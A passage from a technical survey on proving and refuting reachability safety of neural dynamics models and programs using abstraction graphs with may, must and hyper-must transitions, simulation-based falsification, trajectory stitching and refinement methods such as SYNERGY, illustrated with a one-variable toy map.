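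Ball and colleagues applied the method to the partitioning step of the sorting algorithm Quicksort, in a version with a missing array-bounds check. All but one of the transitions in its abstraction were only may transitions, so the original chain theorem could prove only the initial states reachable. With restricted transitions, they proved that every abstract state was reachable, including one that can be reached only by triggering the bug. They also proved that one path was impossible. Neither proof required additional abstract states.

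They worked with programs, where exact predicates are often easy to compute, but the exact image or preimage of a cell under a large relu network can consist of too many pieces to compute. The theorem still works with smaller sets if they are certified. Suppose a tool like PREMAP certifies that every state in [1.93, 1.99] steps into D. The inner approximation in the earlier discussion of backward must transitions showed that steps from the upper half of B reach every state in [1.35, 3.35]. These intervals overlap, so some run goes from B to B to D. This use of network preimages follows from the definitions but has not been tested in the literature on restricted must transitions.

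If two certified sets don't overlap, the path may still be real, because the sets may leave out some states. Ruling out the path requires over-approximations. For example, if a verifier shows that every run from A enters B below 1.15 and that every state in B that steps into D is above 1.85, no run can step from A to B and then directly to D.

### Refutation by simulation

The simplest way to refute safety is to simulate a complete run from the initial set to the unsafe set, which requires no graph. Each state in the run is the successor of the previous one, so the steps are connected. The run therefore needs no must transitions, however many cells it passes through.

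We can also stop simulating a run once it enters a cell from which forward must transitions lead to the unsafe set, because we then know it will fail. No run from the earlier initial set [1, 1.551] violates safety within five steps, but the run from 1.551 reaches 2.574 at the fifth step. This state is in C, which has a forward must transition to D, so those five steps are enough to refute safety.

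For a network that runs in milliseconds, simulating a few more steps would usually give the same answer as the forward must transitions. These transitions mainly help when the failure is many steps away, because a tester who sees only a safe-looking state can't otherwise tell whether to continue.

*Predicate Abstraction with Under-Approximation Refinement* (Păsăreanu, Pelánek and Visser, 2007) describes a search that runs the concrete program but stores only the abstract version of each state. The search continues from a concrete state if its abstract version is new, and otherwise backtracks. Every error it finds is real, and with a finite number of cells the search always ends.

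The search can miss errors, however. From the initial state 1.6 in the toy map, it would move to 1.75 and stop because B is already in storage, although the run would have reached D two steps later. From 1.7 it would find the violation, because each step of that run enters a new cell.

Păsăreanu and colleagues show that neither their search nor the chain theorem always finds more than the other. In one example, a program starts at x = 0 and subtracts 1 while x ≥ 0, and the only predicate is x ≥ 0. The step to a negative number is neither a forward nor a backward must transition, but the search finds it immediately by running the program. In another example, two concrete states fall into the same abstract state and the search continues from only one of them, whereas must transitions cover what happens to both. They also prove that their search reaches every label that the forward must graph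 reaches, because a forward must transition can be taken from whichever concrete state the search kept.

### Stitching short segments together

Finding a complete unsafe run can be hard if only a tiny part of the initial set leads to one. It is much easier to find short segments that would form an unsafe run if the gaps between them were closed. In *Multiple Shooting, CEGAR-based Falsification for Hybrid Systems*, Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2014) search for such segments in a grid of cells and then try to close the gaps.

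Their method doesn't build the whole graph, which would be too large. Each round has four steps:

1. From each cell reached so far, sample several states, simulate each for a short fixed time, and draw an arrow to the cell where the segment ends.
2. Look for paths from an initial cell to an unsafe one, preferring paths with small gaps between the end of one segment and the start of the next.
3. Simulate complete runs from the initial cells of the most promising paths, and stop if one of them is unsafe.
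4. Otherwise, divide the cells into smaller ones and repeat the search near those paths.

If no state is more than ε from the representative point of its cell, each gap is at most 2ε. The gaps along a path with N segments then add up to at most 2Nε, so smaller cells make the gaps smaller. The gap between the sample from A to B and the sample from B to D is 1.95 − 1.05 = 0.9. Splitting B at 1.5 removes the path from A through B to D, because all runs from A stay in the lower half of B.

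Small gaps between segments do not prove that a real run exists. Zutshi and colleagues give an example in which a point moves through a plane until it reaches the line x + y = 4, where it stops permanently. One segment ends just before the line and the next starts just beyond it, with a gap as small as we like, but no real run crosses the line. The complete simulation in step 3 is therefore essential.

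They prove that the segments converge to a real run if, among other conditions, the end of each segment depends continuously on its start. ReLU networks meet this condition, but the proof also relies on a fixed time limit. Without one, the toy map is a counterexample. The initial set [1, 1.55] is safe, and the state 1.55 steps to itself. If the next segment starts at 1.550001, a gap of one millionth, the run reaches D eleven steps later. With a smaller gap, the run still reaches D but takes more steps, so the gap can't shrink to zero if the number of steps is fixed.

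Zutshi and colleagues tested the method on 21 safety properties of systems with up to 14 state variables. They compared it with 100,000 random simulations and with S-Taliro, a tool that optimizes over complete runs. Each tool had ten attempts of up to an hour. Some of the results were:

| System | Violations in 100,000 random runs | Successful S-Taliro attempts | Successful stitching attempts | Mean time for stitching |
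|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, first property | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.4 min |
| Pendulum, second property | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.2 min |
| Bouncing ball | 3 | 1 | 10 | 6.5 min |
| Navigation benchmark, property Q | 7 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 min |
| Lorenz system | 36 | 3 | 10 | 3.1 min |
| Engine idle-speed controller | 70 | 2 | 10 | 7.6 min |

Stitching succeeded in all 210 attempts and S-Taliro in 159. The comparison somewhat favors stitching, which ran on four processor threads while S-Taliro ran on one, so it could do more work within the hour. Zutshi and colleagues aimed for properties that random testing rarely violates, but some were easy to violate. About 13 percent of random runs violated one property of a ball bouncing on an oscillating platform. For the largest system, a quadcopter with 14 state variables, 40 of 1,000 random simulations violated the property. The quadcopter result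 is therefore weak evidence that stitching can find rare failures in systems of this size.

The method treats the simulator as a black box but must be able to start it from any state. This is easy with a neural dynamics model, and a graphics processor can run many one-step segments at once. But the experiments covered hybrid systems rather than neural dynamics models. *Symbolic-Numeric Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Software*, a later paper by Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2016), combines a similar search of the physical system's states with symbolic simulation of the control software.

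Must transitions could reduce the number of gaps to close. The segments 1.7 → 2.15 and 2.8 → 3.35 leave a gap of 0.65 in C, but every state of C steps into D, so the gap doesn't matter. A gap needs to be closed only when some states take the next step and others don't.

Gradients may help close those gaps. *A Trajectory Splicing Approach to Concretizing Counterexamples for Hybrid Systems*, by Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, describes an earlier method that starts with disconnected segments and uses gradient-based optimization to bring their ends together. The method requires knowledge of the system's dynamics and can get stuck in a local optimum. A network's gradients are readily available. For example, the segments 1.62 → 1.83 and 1.95 → 3.15 leave a gap of 0.12. The slope at 1.62 is 4, so moving the start up by 0.12/4 = 0.03 closes the gap and gives the run 1.65 → 1.95 → 3.15.

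## Refuting safety from over-approximation alone

All the refutations so far relied on a witness or a must transition, but may transitions can also refute safety by themselves. *Falsifying safety properties through games on over-approximating models* (Charlton and Huth, 2008) argues this against the usual view that they can only prove safety. A bad path in an over-approximating model may be a false alarm, so tools normally search for a concrete run, use a solver to check whether the path is feasible, or add must transitions. Charlton and Huth instead use the fact that a run can't stop, so it has to follow one of the arrows out of its cell. If all of those arrows lead to cells whose runs end up in the unsafe set, then every run from the original cell ends up there too.

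Gurfinkel and Chechik, in *Why Waste a Perfectly Good Abstraction?*, give the example of a program that sets x to 0 and then tests whether x > 0. Both branches lead to the same line, P1, so a person doesn't need to work out which branch the program takes to see that it reaches P1. The model checkers the paper compares against would first add the predicate x > 0 and start again.

### Must transitions to a set of cells

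A hyper-must transition from a cell a to a set S of cells requires every state in a to have a successor in some cell of S. For a deterministic map f, this means f(a) lies inside the union of the cells in S. A forward must transition is the special case in which S has one member.

Shoham and Grumberg (2004), in *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL*, use hyper-must transitions to keep information that splitting a cell would otherwise destroy. Their example program increases a positive integer x and then enters a loop, where an odd x becomes −1 and an even x goes up by one. If the abstraction has one cell for all positive x in the loop, the starting cell has a forward must transition to it. Splitting the loop cell into odd and even removes this transition, because some starting values lead to an odd x and others to an even x. A hyper-must transition to the pair replaces it. Since both cells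 in the pair lead to −1, the abstraction can still prove that every run reaches a negative number.

A cell can have exponentially many hyper-must transitions. But Shoham and Grumberg point out that one is always available without extra computation, the transition to the set of all the cell's may successors. Every state in the cell has a next state, and the may transitions cover every real step, so that next state lies in one of the successor cells.

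If the map f is deterministic, the cells don't overlap and the may transitions are exact, the hyper-must transition from a to the set of all its may successors has the smallest possible target set. Any hyper-must target set has to include every cell that f(a) meets, and those cells are the exact may successors. All other hyper-must transitions from a therefore lead to larger sets and add nothing. If the enclosure of f(a) is loose, the set of may successors is too large, and a tighter verifier can shrink it.

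A hyper-must transition from a to S does not guarantee that any state of a reaches a particular member of S. The toy map has one from B to {B, C, D}, but this alone doesn't show that any state of B steps into D. Onderka and Ratschan ran into this limit in their landing gear example, where a path through hyper-must transitions didn't have to match a real run, and they needed a further refinement. To conclude something about every state of a, we need it to be true of every member of S.

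### Charlton and Huth's game

Charlton and Huth turn this reasoning into a game on the may graph of a program. Player F tries to force the run into a bad state, and player P tries to prevent it. Each node of the graph belongs to one player, who picks the next arrow whenever the run is there. They call a node hopeless if one of three rules applies:

1. Every state the node represents is bad.
2. The node belongs to P, and all its successors are hopeless.
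3. The node belongs to F, and at least one of its successors is hopeless.

A computer applies the rules until they yield no new hopeless nodes.

Two assumptions about programs determine who owns each node. The first is that execution never stops without a reason, so at least one arrow out of every node is real. The second is that most statements are deterministic and free choices, such as arbitrary inputs, occur only at known points. F owns those points, because every option there is available and one bad input is enough to show a fault. P owns all other nodes, where several arrows mean only that the abstraction doesn't determine which one the run follows.

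The longer example generates a natural number n and computes its integer square root, with an incorrect loop condition. The abstraction records only whether each variable is negative, zero or positive. F chooses a positive n. P can still choose whether n − 1 is zero or positive, but both options lead to the error state, so the program is faulty. If P chose n instead, P would pick zero and avoid the error.

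### The rule for a neural dynamics model

A network with no free input has no choice points, so every cell belongs to P and only two rules remain. The first marks a cell as hopeless if it lies entirely in the unsafe set, and the second marks a cell as hopeless if all its may successors are hopeless. Every state in a hopeless cell reaches the unsafe set, so the cell is universally refuted.

The proof follows the order in which the algorithm finds the cells. Let round 0 contain the unsafe cells, and let round k contain the cells whose successors all appeared in earlier rounds. Take any state x in a cell of round k. Its successor f(x) lies in some cell. The may transitions include every real step, so the graph has an arrow from x's cell to that cell, which must have appeared in an earlier round. Each step therefore lowers the round by at least one until the run reaches an unsafe cell, which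 takes at most k steps.

In the four-cell graph with exact images, D is hopeless from the start, and C becomes hopeless in round 1 because its only arrow leads to D. B has arrows to B, C and D. A path can stay in B forever, so B is not hopeless, which is correct because more than half of its states are safe. A has arrows only to A and B, so it is not hopeless either.

This adds nothing to the earlier must search, which also refuted C and D. The difference appears when we cut B at 1.6 and 1.7:

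| Cell | Image | May successors | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | {3.35} | D | 0 |
| C | {3.35} | D | 1 |
| [1.7, 2) | [2.15, 3.35) | C, D | 2 |
| [1.6, 1.7) | [1.75, 2.15) | [1.7, 2), C | 3 |
| [1, 1.6) | [1.1, 1.75) | itself, [1.6, 1.7), [1.7, 2) | never |
| A | [0.6, 1.1) | A, [1, 1.6) | never |

The image of [1.7, 2) straddles the boundary at 3, and the image of [1.6, 1.7) straddles the boundary at 2, so neither interval has a forward must transition. Ordinary three-valued model checking therefore gives "unknown" for both. The new rule refutes safety for both using only the verifier's enclosures.

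The enclosures still have to be tight enough. With the crude interval for C, which overlaps all four cells, including A, neither C nor anything that depends on it would be hopeless. Widening the enclosures to allow for rounding makes the refutation valid for the actual program as well.

If a cell isn't hopeless, at least one of its successors isn't either. Moving from one such successor to the next gives an endless path that never enters an unsafe cell. Some other map with the same may transitions could follow that path, so no argument based on the may graph alone could refute the cell. Since the graph is finite, the path must repeat a cell, so we can find the hopeless cells by deleting the unsafe ones and checking which of the rest have no path to a cycle.

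### When the next state is outside every cell

A run of a network never stops, but it can leave the region that the cells cover. Suppose the cells cover only [1.5, 4] and one of them is [1.5, 1.51). Its image is [1.35, 1.39), which meets no cell, so the cell has no arrows. "All its successors are hopeless" is then true because it has no successors, and the rule refutes the cell even though all its runs settle safely at 1.2. Charlton and Huth rule out this case in their proof by showing that every node representing at least one state has a successor. A graph of a network has this property only if its builder ensures it.

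The remedy is to add a cell for everything outside the region and draw an arrow to it from every cell whose enclosure extends beyond the region. If nothing is known about the network outside the region, the outside cell needs arrows to itself and to every other cell. Safety can then be neither proved nor refuted for a cell with an arrow to the outside. If leaving the region counts as a failure, the outside cell is unsafe.

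This matters for graphs like the handwriting graph of Yang and colleagues, which contains every real step that stays within the working region. If such a graph has no outside cell, the rule could classify safe cells as unsafe.

### The self-loop obstacle

The rule can fail to refute a cell even when every state in it is unsafe. For example, the cell [1.5625, 1.625) is followed by [1.625, 1.7) and [1.7, 2), which are both hopeless. The image of the first cell is [1.6, 1.85), which overlaps that cell between 1.6 and 1.625. The first cell therefore has an arrow to itself, which a path can follow forever.

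Every run leaves the cell within two steps. Only the states below 1.56875 stay in the cell for another step. They land at 1.6 or above, and the next step takes them to 1.75 or above. The graph doesn't record where in the cell a run has landed, so it can't show that a run can follow the arrow from the cell back to itself at most once.

Whether a cell has a loop depends on how far the map moves its states relative to the cell's width. Above 1.55, each step quadruples a state's distance from 1.55. A cell there does not overlap its image if its far edge is at most four times as far from 1.55 as its near edge. The edges of [1.5625, 1.625) are 0.0125 and 0.075 from 1.55, a ratio of six, so this cell overlaps its image and has a loop.

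Many neural dynamics models take steps much shorter than this. The learned robot simulator of Xu and colleagues covers about 17 milliseconds per step. A pole turning at one radian per second then moves 0.017 radians per step, so it takes about six steps to cross a cell 0.1 radians wide. Nearly every cell would have an arrow to itself, and the rule would refute very little without further work. Longer cycles cause the same problem, because two cells can have arrows to each other even if no run alternates between them forever.

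### Removing the loop

One remedy is to split the cell. If we cut [1.5625, 1.625) at 1.59, the lower part has the image [1.6, 1.71) and the upper part has the image [1.71, 1.85). Neither image overlaps the part it came from, and all the successors of both parts are hopeless, so both parts are hopeless too. Cutting at exactly 1.6 would be less reliable, because the lower part's image would start at the cut and a tiny rounding margin would restore the loop.

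Splitting can take many rounds. Gurfinkel and Chechik describe a program that sets x to 10 and subtracts 1 until x is no longer positive. To show that the loop ends, their method adds the predicates x > 0, x > 1, and so on through x > 10. The method reuses earlier results to save work, but the number of predicates still grows with the length of the loop.

Another remedy is to enclose the result of several network steps at once. After two steps, the image of [1.5625, 1.625) is [1.75, 2.75), which lies inside the hopeless cells [1.7, 2) and C, so the cell is hopeless. We don't need to check the intermediate step, because entering the unsafe set early would also be a failure. But a proof of safety would have to check it, since a run could pass through the unsafe set at that step. Enclosures usually get looser as the number of steps grows, though.

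Peper and colleagues' shrinking procedure does something similar for a single cell. Here it leaves [1.6, 1.625) after one round and nothing after two, which justifies deleting the cell's arrow to itself before applying the rule.

Deleting such arrows based on sampled traces is dangerous here, although it was harmless for proofs of safety. Suppose someone deletes the arrow from B to itself because no trace had more than 100 points in B. The remaining arrows from B lead to C and D, so B becomes hopeless. Every run eventually leaves A, so deleting A's arrow to itself is justified, but then A's only remaining arrow leads to B. Under the rule, the whole state space would count as unsafe, including A, which is entirely safe.

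The last remedy is to find a quantity that decreases by at least a fixed amount at each step and can't fall below zero while the run stays in the cell. Such quantities are a standard way to prove that program loops end. For [1.5625, 1.625), we can use the distance to the upper edge, 1.625 − x. Each step reduces it by

f(x) − x = 3x − 4.65 ≥ 0.0375,

and the cell is only 0.0625 wide, so no run can stay for more than one step. The verifier has to bound the difference f(x) − x as a whole. Bounding f(x) and x separately gives only 1.6 − 1.625 = −0.025, which doesn't show any progress.

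A well-chosen quantity can replace a lot of splitting. The cell [1.5501, 2) contains nearly all the unsafe states of B. On this cell, f(x) − x is at least 0.0003, so every run leaves within 1,500 steps. Its other successors are C and D, so the whole cell is hopeless. The bound is loose, since even the run from 1.5501 leaves after seven steps, but any finite bound is enough for the refutation. On the open interval (1.55, 2), no fixed decrease exists, because runs that start closer to 1.55 take longer and longer to leave.

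These remedies follow from the definitions. Charlton and Huth worked with programs and did not discuss how to remove loops or apply the game to a network.

### Comparison with other kinds of must transition

The rule already covers any forward must transition found by a single enclosure, because a cell whose enclosure lies inside one other cell has only that may successor. Some forward must transitions are harder to prove. With interval arithmetic, for example, proving the transition from C to D required dividing C into pieces. That proof justifies deleting C's three false arrows, after which C is hopeless.

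Charlton and Huth also add known must transitions to their game by giving a node that has them to F and keeping only those transitions. The resulting game refutes everything that the must transitions alone refute. But for some programs this change weakens the original game, and they leave open how often that happens in practice. It can't happen for a deterministic map on cells that don't overlap, because a forward must transition there leads to the cell's only real successor, so the change removes only false transitions.

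The rule also holds after a cell is split. If a hopeless cell is split, the successors of each part are parts of the old successors, so each part is hopeless too. This assumes that the verifier never gives a part a successor that it had already excluded for the whole cell. Some verifiers can add such successors, but keeping the old exclusions prevents this.

*Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, 2004) treats every hyper-must transition as a small game in which the system picks a set of cells and nondeterminism then picks a member of that set. The framework covers systems that already have two players, such as a controller and its environment, and gives both players may and must moves. For any goal, either one player can guarantee it, the other can guarantee its opposite, or either might be able to win, depending on details the abstraction omits. For a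 network without inputs, these outcomes correspond to cells that are proved safe, hopeless or undecided.

The frameworks of de Alfaro and colleagues and of Shoham and Grumberg handle many more properties than safety, but they need two sets of transitions, while Charlton and Huth need only one. Gurfinkel and Chechik avoid storing hyper-must transitions by building a similar rule into their model checker, Yasm. Yasm found the fault in a 4,065-line program in 5.7 seconds, using 20 predicates and 12 rounds of refinement. This is weak evidence for the rule itself, because Gurfinkel and Chechik had set the tool to prefer new predicates over more precise abstractions and didn't measure what the rule contributed.

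### What sampling still adds

One initial state in a hopeless cell is enough to refute safety for an initial set. Random tests would probably miss the unsafe part of the earlier initial set [1, 1.551]. But its upper end, 1.551, lies in the hopeless cell [1.5501, 2), so we can find the failure by comparing the two intervals' end points, without running the network.

Running it is still a useful check on the verifier, because every run from [1.6, 1.7) should reach D within three steps. If one doesn't, an enclosure or the code that draws the arrows must be wrong.

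Sampling is more necessary for cells that contain both safe and unsafe states. The rule will never refute B, however tight the enclosures are, but the run from 1.95 into D immediately gives an existential refutation.

Sampled runs can also help decide how to handle a cell with an arrow to itself. If a run from the cell enters a region already proved safe, the cell can't be hopeless, and only splitting it can help. A run from 1.2 shows this for B once [1, 1.5) has been proved safe. If all sampled runs from a cell reach the unsafe set within a few steps, as they do from [1.5625, 1.625), the loop may be an artifact of the abstraction. The longest of those runs suggests how many network steps to enclose at once.

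## Measuring and reducing what stays unknown

Some cells are still "unknown" after every search of the graph. The builder of the abstraction can then give the verifier and the falsifier more computing time, or split those cells. Which of these helps depends on why the verdict is unknown.

### Loose bounds and mixed cells

A may transition without a witness indicates that the computation was too weak to determine whether any state takes it. Either no state does and the verifier's enclosure is too wide, or some state does and the falsifier hasn't found it. A tighter enclosure can rule out the transition in the first case, and a longer search can find a witness in the second.

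A different problem arises when some states of a cell take a transition and others don't, because the cause is the cell itself. In the toy map, 1.95 steps from B into D, while 1.2 stays in B. No verifier can remove the arrow from B to D, because 1.95 takes it, or turn it into a forward must transition, because 1.2 doesn't. Separating the two kinds of state requires splitting B.

The labeling procedure shows which problem a cell has. Suppose that the model is deterministic, the cells don't overlap, and every may transition has a witness. If a cell has only one outgoing may transition, that transition is also a forward must transition, since the cell's states can't move to any other cell. If it has several, the cell contains states whose successors are in different cells, since each transition has its own witness and each witness has only one successor.

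The crude interval bounds gave the toy map thirteen may transitions. Sampling finds witnesses for seven of them. The other six lead from C and D to A, B and C, and they leave A, B and C undecided, a total length of 3. Computing exact images removes these six transitions and refutes C, which reduces the undecided length to 2. Every remaining transition has a witness, so better bounds on single steps can't reduce the undecided length further.

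### Two measures

These two problems need separate measures. One is the number of may transitions that have no witness, which measures the work left for the verifier and the falsifier. The count should include only transitions that leave undecided cells, because the others can't change a verdict. Even then, it might never reach zero in practice, since an enclosure with a margin for rounding can touch a neighboring cell that no state reaches.

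The other measure is the volume (or length, for a model with one variable) of the undecided region, made up of the cells that are neither proved safe nor universally refuted. The cells proved safe form an inner estimate of the set of safe initial states, and adding the undecided cells gives an outer estimate. The true set lies between these two estimates, which differ by the undecided region.

The volume weights all states equally, but even a tiny undecided region matters if the system starts there. The model is safe if every initial state lies inside the inner estimate, and unsafe if any initial state lies outside the outer estimate.

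The number of transitions that only some states in a cell take is a poor measure of progress, because splitting cells tends to increase it even as the undecided region shrinks.

### Cutting the toy map

The following table shows the effect of adding cuts, starting from the four cells with exact images. A cell counts as proved safe if no path of may transitions leads from it to D, and as refuted if all its may successors are refuted.

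| New cuts | New verdicts | Inner estimate | Outer estimate | Undecided length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | C and D refuted | empty | [0, 2) | 2 |
| 1.5 | A and [1, 1.5) safe | [0, 1.5) | [0, 2) | 0.5 |
| 1.75 | [1.75, 2) refuted | [0, 1.5) | [0, 1.75) | 0.25 |
| 1.625 | [1.625, 1.75) refuted | [0, 1.5) | [0, 1.625) | 0.125 |
| 1.5625 | none | [0, 1.5) | [0, 1.625) | 0.125 |
| 1.53125 and 1.59375 | [1.5, 1.53125) safe, [1.5625, 1.625) refuted in two parts | [0, 1.53125) | [0, 1.5625) | 0.03125 |

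The first cut has the largest effect. It proves A safe without dividing A, because all the states of B that A reaches lie below 1.5 and stay below it. A is still mixed after this cut, since some of its states stay in A and others leave, but all of them are safe. Cutting a mixed cell further is unnecessary if all its successors have the same definite verdict.

The cut at 1.5625 settles neither part, because one contains 1.55 and the other has an arrow to itself, which blocks refutation. Halving both parts removes this self-loop. A self-loop does not block a proof of safety. The next halving, at 1.546875, gives a lower part that also has an arrow to itself, but its other arrows lead only to safe cells, so it is immediately proved safe.

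Over the table, the number of cells grows from 4 to 10, and the number of arrows that only part of a cell takes grows from 5 to 15. If the refutation rule accepted only chains of ordinary forward must transitions, the same ten cells would leave [1.53125, 2) undecided, a length of 0.46875 rather than 0.03125.

Halving the last undecided cell twice more reduces the undecided length to about 0.008, but further halving never reduces it to zero. The state 1.55 maps to itself and is safe, while every state just above it is unsafe. Each cell in the table includes its lower edge and excludes its upper edge, so the cell that contains 1.55 always also contains unsafe states.

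Cutting exactly at 1.55 and giving that state to the lower cell would not settle the upper cell. Every state in the upper cell would be unsafe, but runs that start closer to 1.55 take longer to reach D, with no upper limit on the time. A refutation from a finite graph always implies such a limit, so no finite graph can refute the whole upper cell.

With more variables, the boundary between safe and unsafe states is usually a surface, and the undecided cells lie along it. If the surface is smooth, halving the side length of these cells roughly halves the undecided volume but multiplies the number of undecided cells by 2ᵈ⁻¹, where d is the number of variables. With six variables, each halving multiplies the number of undecided cells by 32.

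The refinement method in *Abstraction-Refinement and Modularity in µ-Calculus Model Checking* (Shoham, 2009) is guaranteed to end with a definite answer if the concrete model is finite. A network in 32-bit arithmetic is finite, so the guarantee applies in principle. With three variables, however, the refinement might have to separate a large share of about 10²⁷ states.

### Finding the cell to cut

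Halving every cell along every side would be wasteful. With six variables, each cell would become 64, including cells that already have definite verdicts.

Counterexample-guided refinement uses a false alarm to decide where to split abstract states. In 2003, Shoham and Grumberg proposed a three-valued alternative for CTL that uses the cause of an unknown verdict instead. Shoham extended the idea to the μ-calculus. The method retraces the model checker's steps to find where the uncertainty began and refines the graph there. It reuses definite verdicts in the next round.

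For safety, the arrows that led the may search to mark each cell show where an unknown verdict comes from. In the four-cell graph, the search marked A because of its arrow to B, and B because of its arrows to C and D. C and D are already refuted, so the search for a cause ends at B. A and B are both unknown because only part of B steps into C or D. Cutting A at 0.5 would leave both halves unknown, because they still lead to B.

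The witness labels can help show whether the cell at the end of the trail needs to be cut. If some of its arrows lack witnesses, tightening the verifier's bounds may be enough. In the crude graph, for example, every sample from C lands in D, so the arrows from C to A, B and C itself have no witnesses. If all the arrows have witnesses, the builder has to cut the cell. This test follows from the definitions, but Shoham's method doesn't include it.

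The trail shows which cell to cut, but not the best place to cut it. Cutting B at 1.9125 separates exactly the states that step into D from the rest. This cut refutes safety for [1.9125, 2) but leaves A unknown, whereas cutting at 1.5 proves A safe.

### Verdicts that a cut can destroy

Cutting a cell can also turn a definite verdict into an unknown one. The cell [1, 1.5) has a forward must transition to itself, so the statement "some next state lies between 1 and 1.5" is true there. If the cell is cut at 1.25, the lower half maps to [1.1, 1.225) and has a forward must transition to itself. The upper half maps to [1.225, 1.35), which straddles the cut, so it has may transitions to both halves but a forward must transition to neither, and the statement becomes unknown there.

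Refutations can disappear in the same way, as when a cut through D removed a forward must transition into it. Proofs of safety cannot, because they use only may transitions, and exact images of smaller cells never add a path to D.

A refinement is monotonic if it preserves every definite verdict. Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan tried to ensure this by keeping the old cells alongside the new ones. In the example, [1.25, 1.5) would have a forward must transition to the old cell [1, 1.5), and the statement would stay true. Shoham shows that this is not enough, because the forward must transitions still lead to the old cell, while the facts uncovered by the refinement belong to the new ones. The checker can't combine the two, so the property that prompted the refinement can stay unknown.

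Hyper-must transitions solve the problem. Every state in [1.25, 1.5) steps into one of the two halves, so the cell has a hyper-must transition to the pair. The statement is true in both halves, so it is true for the cell.

In their 2004 work, Shoham and Grumberg also found a way to obtain these transitions without new proofs, which Shoham describes in detail. After a cut, each new cell inherits the hyper-must transitions of its parent:

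1. Replace each cell in the target set by its parts.
2. Remove every part to which the new cell has no may transition.

For example, B has a hyper-must transition to {B, C, D}. After B is cut at 1.5, its lower half has a hyper-must transition to {[1, 1.5), [1.5, 2), C, D}. This half's only may transition is to itself, so only [1, 1.5) remains in the target set, and the hyper-must transition becomes an ordinary forward must transition. Shoham proves that each graph in such a sequence preserves every definite verdict of the graph before it.

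This bookkeeping is unnecessary for a deterministic network, because a cell's may successors already form a hyper-must target, as long as the builder keeps the exclusions proved for the parent cell.

### The most that given cells can show

Shoham and Grumberg prove in *3-Valued Abstraction* (2006) that if the cells don't overlap, a graph with exact may transitions and all hyper-must transitions is as precise as the cells allow. No other three-valued model of the same general kind, built on the same cells, gives a definite answer where this graph gives "unknown".

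This supports the earlier diagnosis of the toy map. Once its seven may transitions are exact, no additional kind of transition between the four cells can decide A or B. But the theorem covers only models that describe one step at a time, so it doesn't rule out gains from enclosing two network steps at once, as in the earlier refutation of [1.5625, 1.625).

Overlapping cells are harder to handle. Suppose D consisted of the cells [3, 3.4] and [3.3, 4]. All states of C step to 3.35, which lies in both. An arrow to the first cell alone would prove that the next state is at most 3.4, and an arrow to the second alone would prove that it is at least 3.3. Either arrow covers every real step, but a graph with both arrows proves neither bound, because each cell contains states that violate one of them. Shoham and Grumberg therefore introduce may hyper-transitions, which keep the two arrows as separate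 alternatives and aren't needed when the cells are disjoint.

The paper also avoids listing exponentially many hyper-transitions by testing a set of cells only when model checking requires it. To refute safety for a cell, for instance, the checker tests whether every state of the cell steps into one of the successors refuted so far. For formulas that don't nest one kind of repetition inside another, the number of tests is at most proportional to the square of the number of cells times the length of the formula. For a network, each test only has to compare a stored enclosure with the refuted cells.

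### Properties that keep changing

Without must transitions, refinement can keep changing some answers indefinitely. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) studies how the truth of CTL formulas changes when graphs with only may transitions are refined. A formula is a "pure weak button" if it may never become true but, once true, stays true in all further refinements, as safety does. A formula is a "switch" if further refinement can always make it true and can always make it false.

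A statement that a path exists can become false after a single refinement. In the four-cell graph, "some path leads from A to D" is true before the cut at 1.5 and false after it. The handwriting formula about a path from the start cell to cell 12 could also become false on a finer partition.

Piribauer and Zschuppe construct a system with arbitrarily many independent switches among its finite abstractions. They prove that no general laws govern how the truth values of CTL formulas about this system change under refinement, beyond those that the structure of refinement imposes on any property. They describe this as a partly negative result for efforts to extend refinement beyond properties of all paths. Their analysis does not cover models with may and must transitions, where a monotonic refinement keeps every definite answer.

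If one refinement permanently establishes a property and a different refinement permanently establishes another, the concrete system always has both properties. Two teams could therefore use different partitions of the same network to check two unsafe sets, without building the common refinement.

### SYNERGY

Tests can also help choose the cell to cut. Gulavani, Henzinger and colleagues (2006), in *SYNERGY*, describe an algorithm that searches for an error and a proof at the same time. It stores the runs that it has tested, together with a graph of regions, which are cells of program states. Each round works as follows:

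1. If a stored run has reached the error, report it. If the graph has no path from the initial regions to the error, report a proof.
2. Otherwise, choose a path to the error that begins with the regions of a stored run and continues only through regions that no stored run has visited. The boundary between the two parts is the frontier.
3. Search for a new test that follows the path at least one step past the frontier.
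4. If there is such a test, run it and store all its states. It may leave the path after that step.
5. If there is none, cut the last tested region into the states that can step into the next region and those that can't.

The cut removes the arrow that no tested run could follow. Gulavani and colleagues explain that the frontier is a promising place to cut because every test so far has left the path there, which suggests that the path becomes impossible at that point.

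In one example, a program runs a loop 1,000 times and then reaches an error if its input a is zero or negative. A tool guided only by false alarms considers paths with too few rounds of the loop and adds a predicate for each value of the counter, about 1,000 in total. SYNERGY first runs a test with an input such as a = 45, which completes the loop and stops just before the error. The next path it considers follows this run through all 1,000 rounds and then takes the final step into the error. An input such as −5 follows that path, so the algorithm finds the error without cutting any region.

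If a program has n branches in a row, directed testing alone may need 2ⁿ tests to cover every path, while SYNERGY can prove the property in a number of rounds proportional to n.

SYNERGY also stops earlier than the older Lee–Yannakakis method, which keeps cutting until every arrow from a reachable region is a forward must transition. SYNERGY can stop as soon as no path leads to the error. In the toy map, it could stop after the cut at 1.5, while the Lee–Yannakakis method would go on to cut A at 0.8 and 0.4.

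Gulavani and colleagues prove that every error and every proof that SYNERGY reports is correct, but the algorithm may run forever. In one example, x and y start at 0 and a loop adds x to y as long as y isn't negative. The algorithm splits states by whether y < 0, then whether y + x < 0, then whether y + 2x < 0, and so on, without establishing that x is never negative. An optional step can generalize from such a sequence.

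They compared their tool, Yogi, with their own implementation of Lee–Yannakakis and with SLAM, Microsoft's existing model checker for C programs. The test set was 20 small programs, with a limit of 20 minutes each. Yogi finished all 20, but on the last four it used the generalization step, which the other tools lacked. Of the other 16, SLAM finished 14 and Lee–Yannakakis seven. SLAM was faster than Yogi on nine of its 14. The five on which Yogi was faster all contained loops, which fits the explanation that tests help most during long runs.

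### DASH, SMASH and the Yogi evaluation

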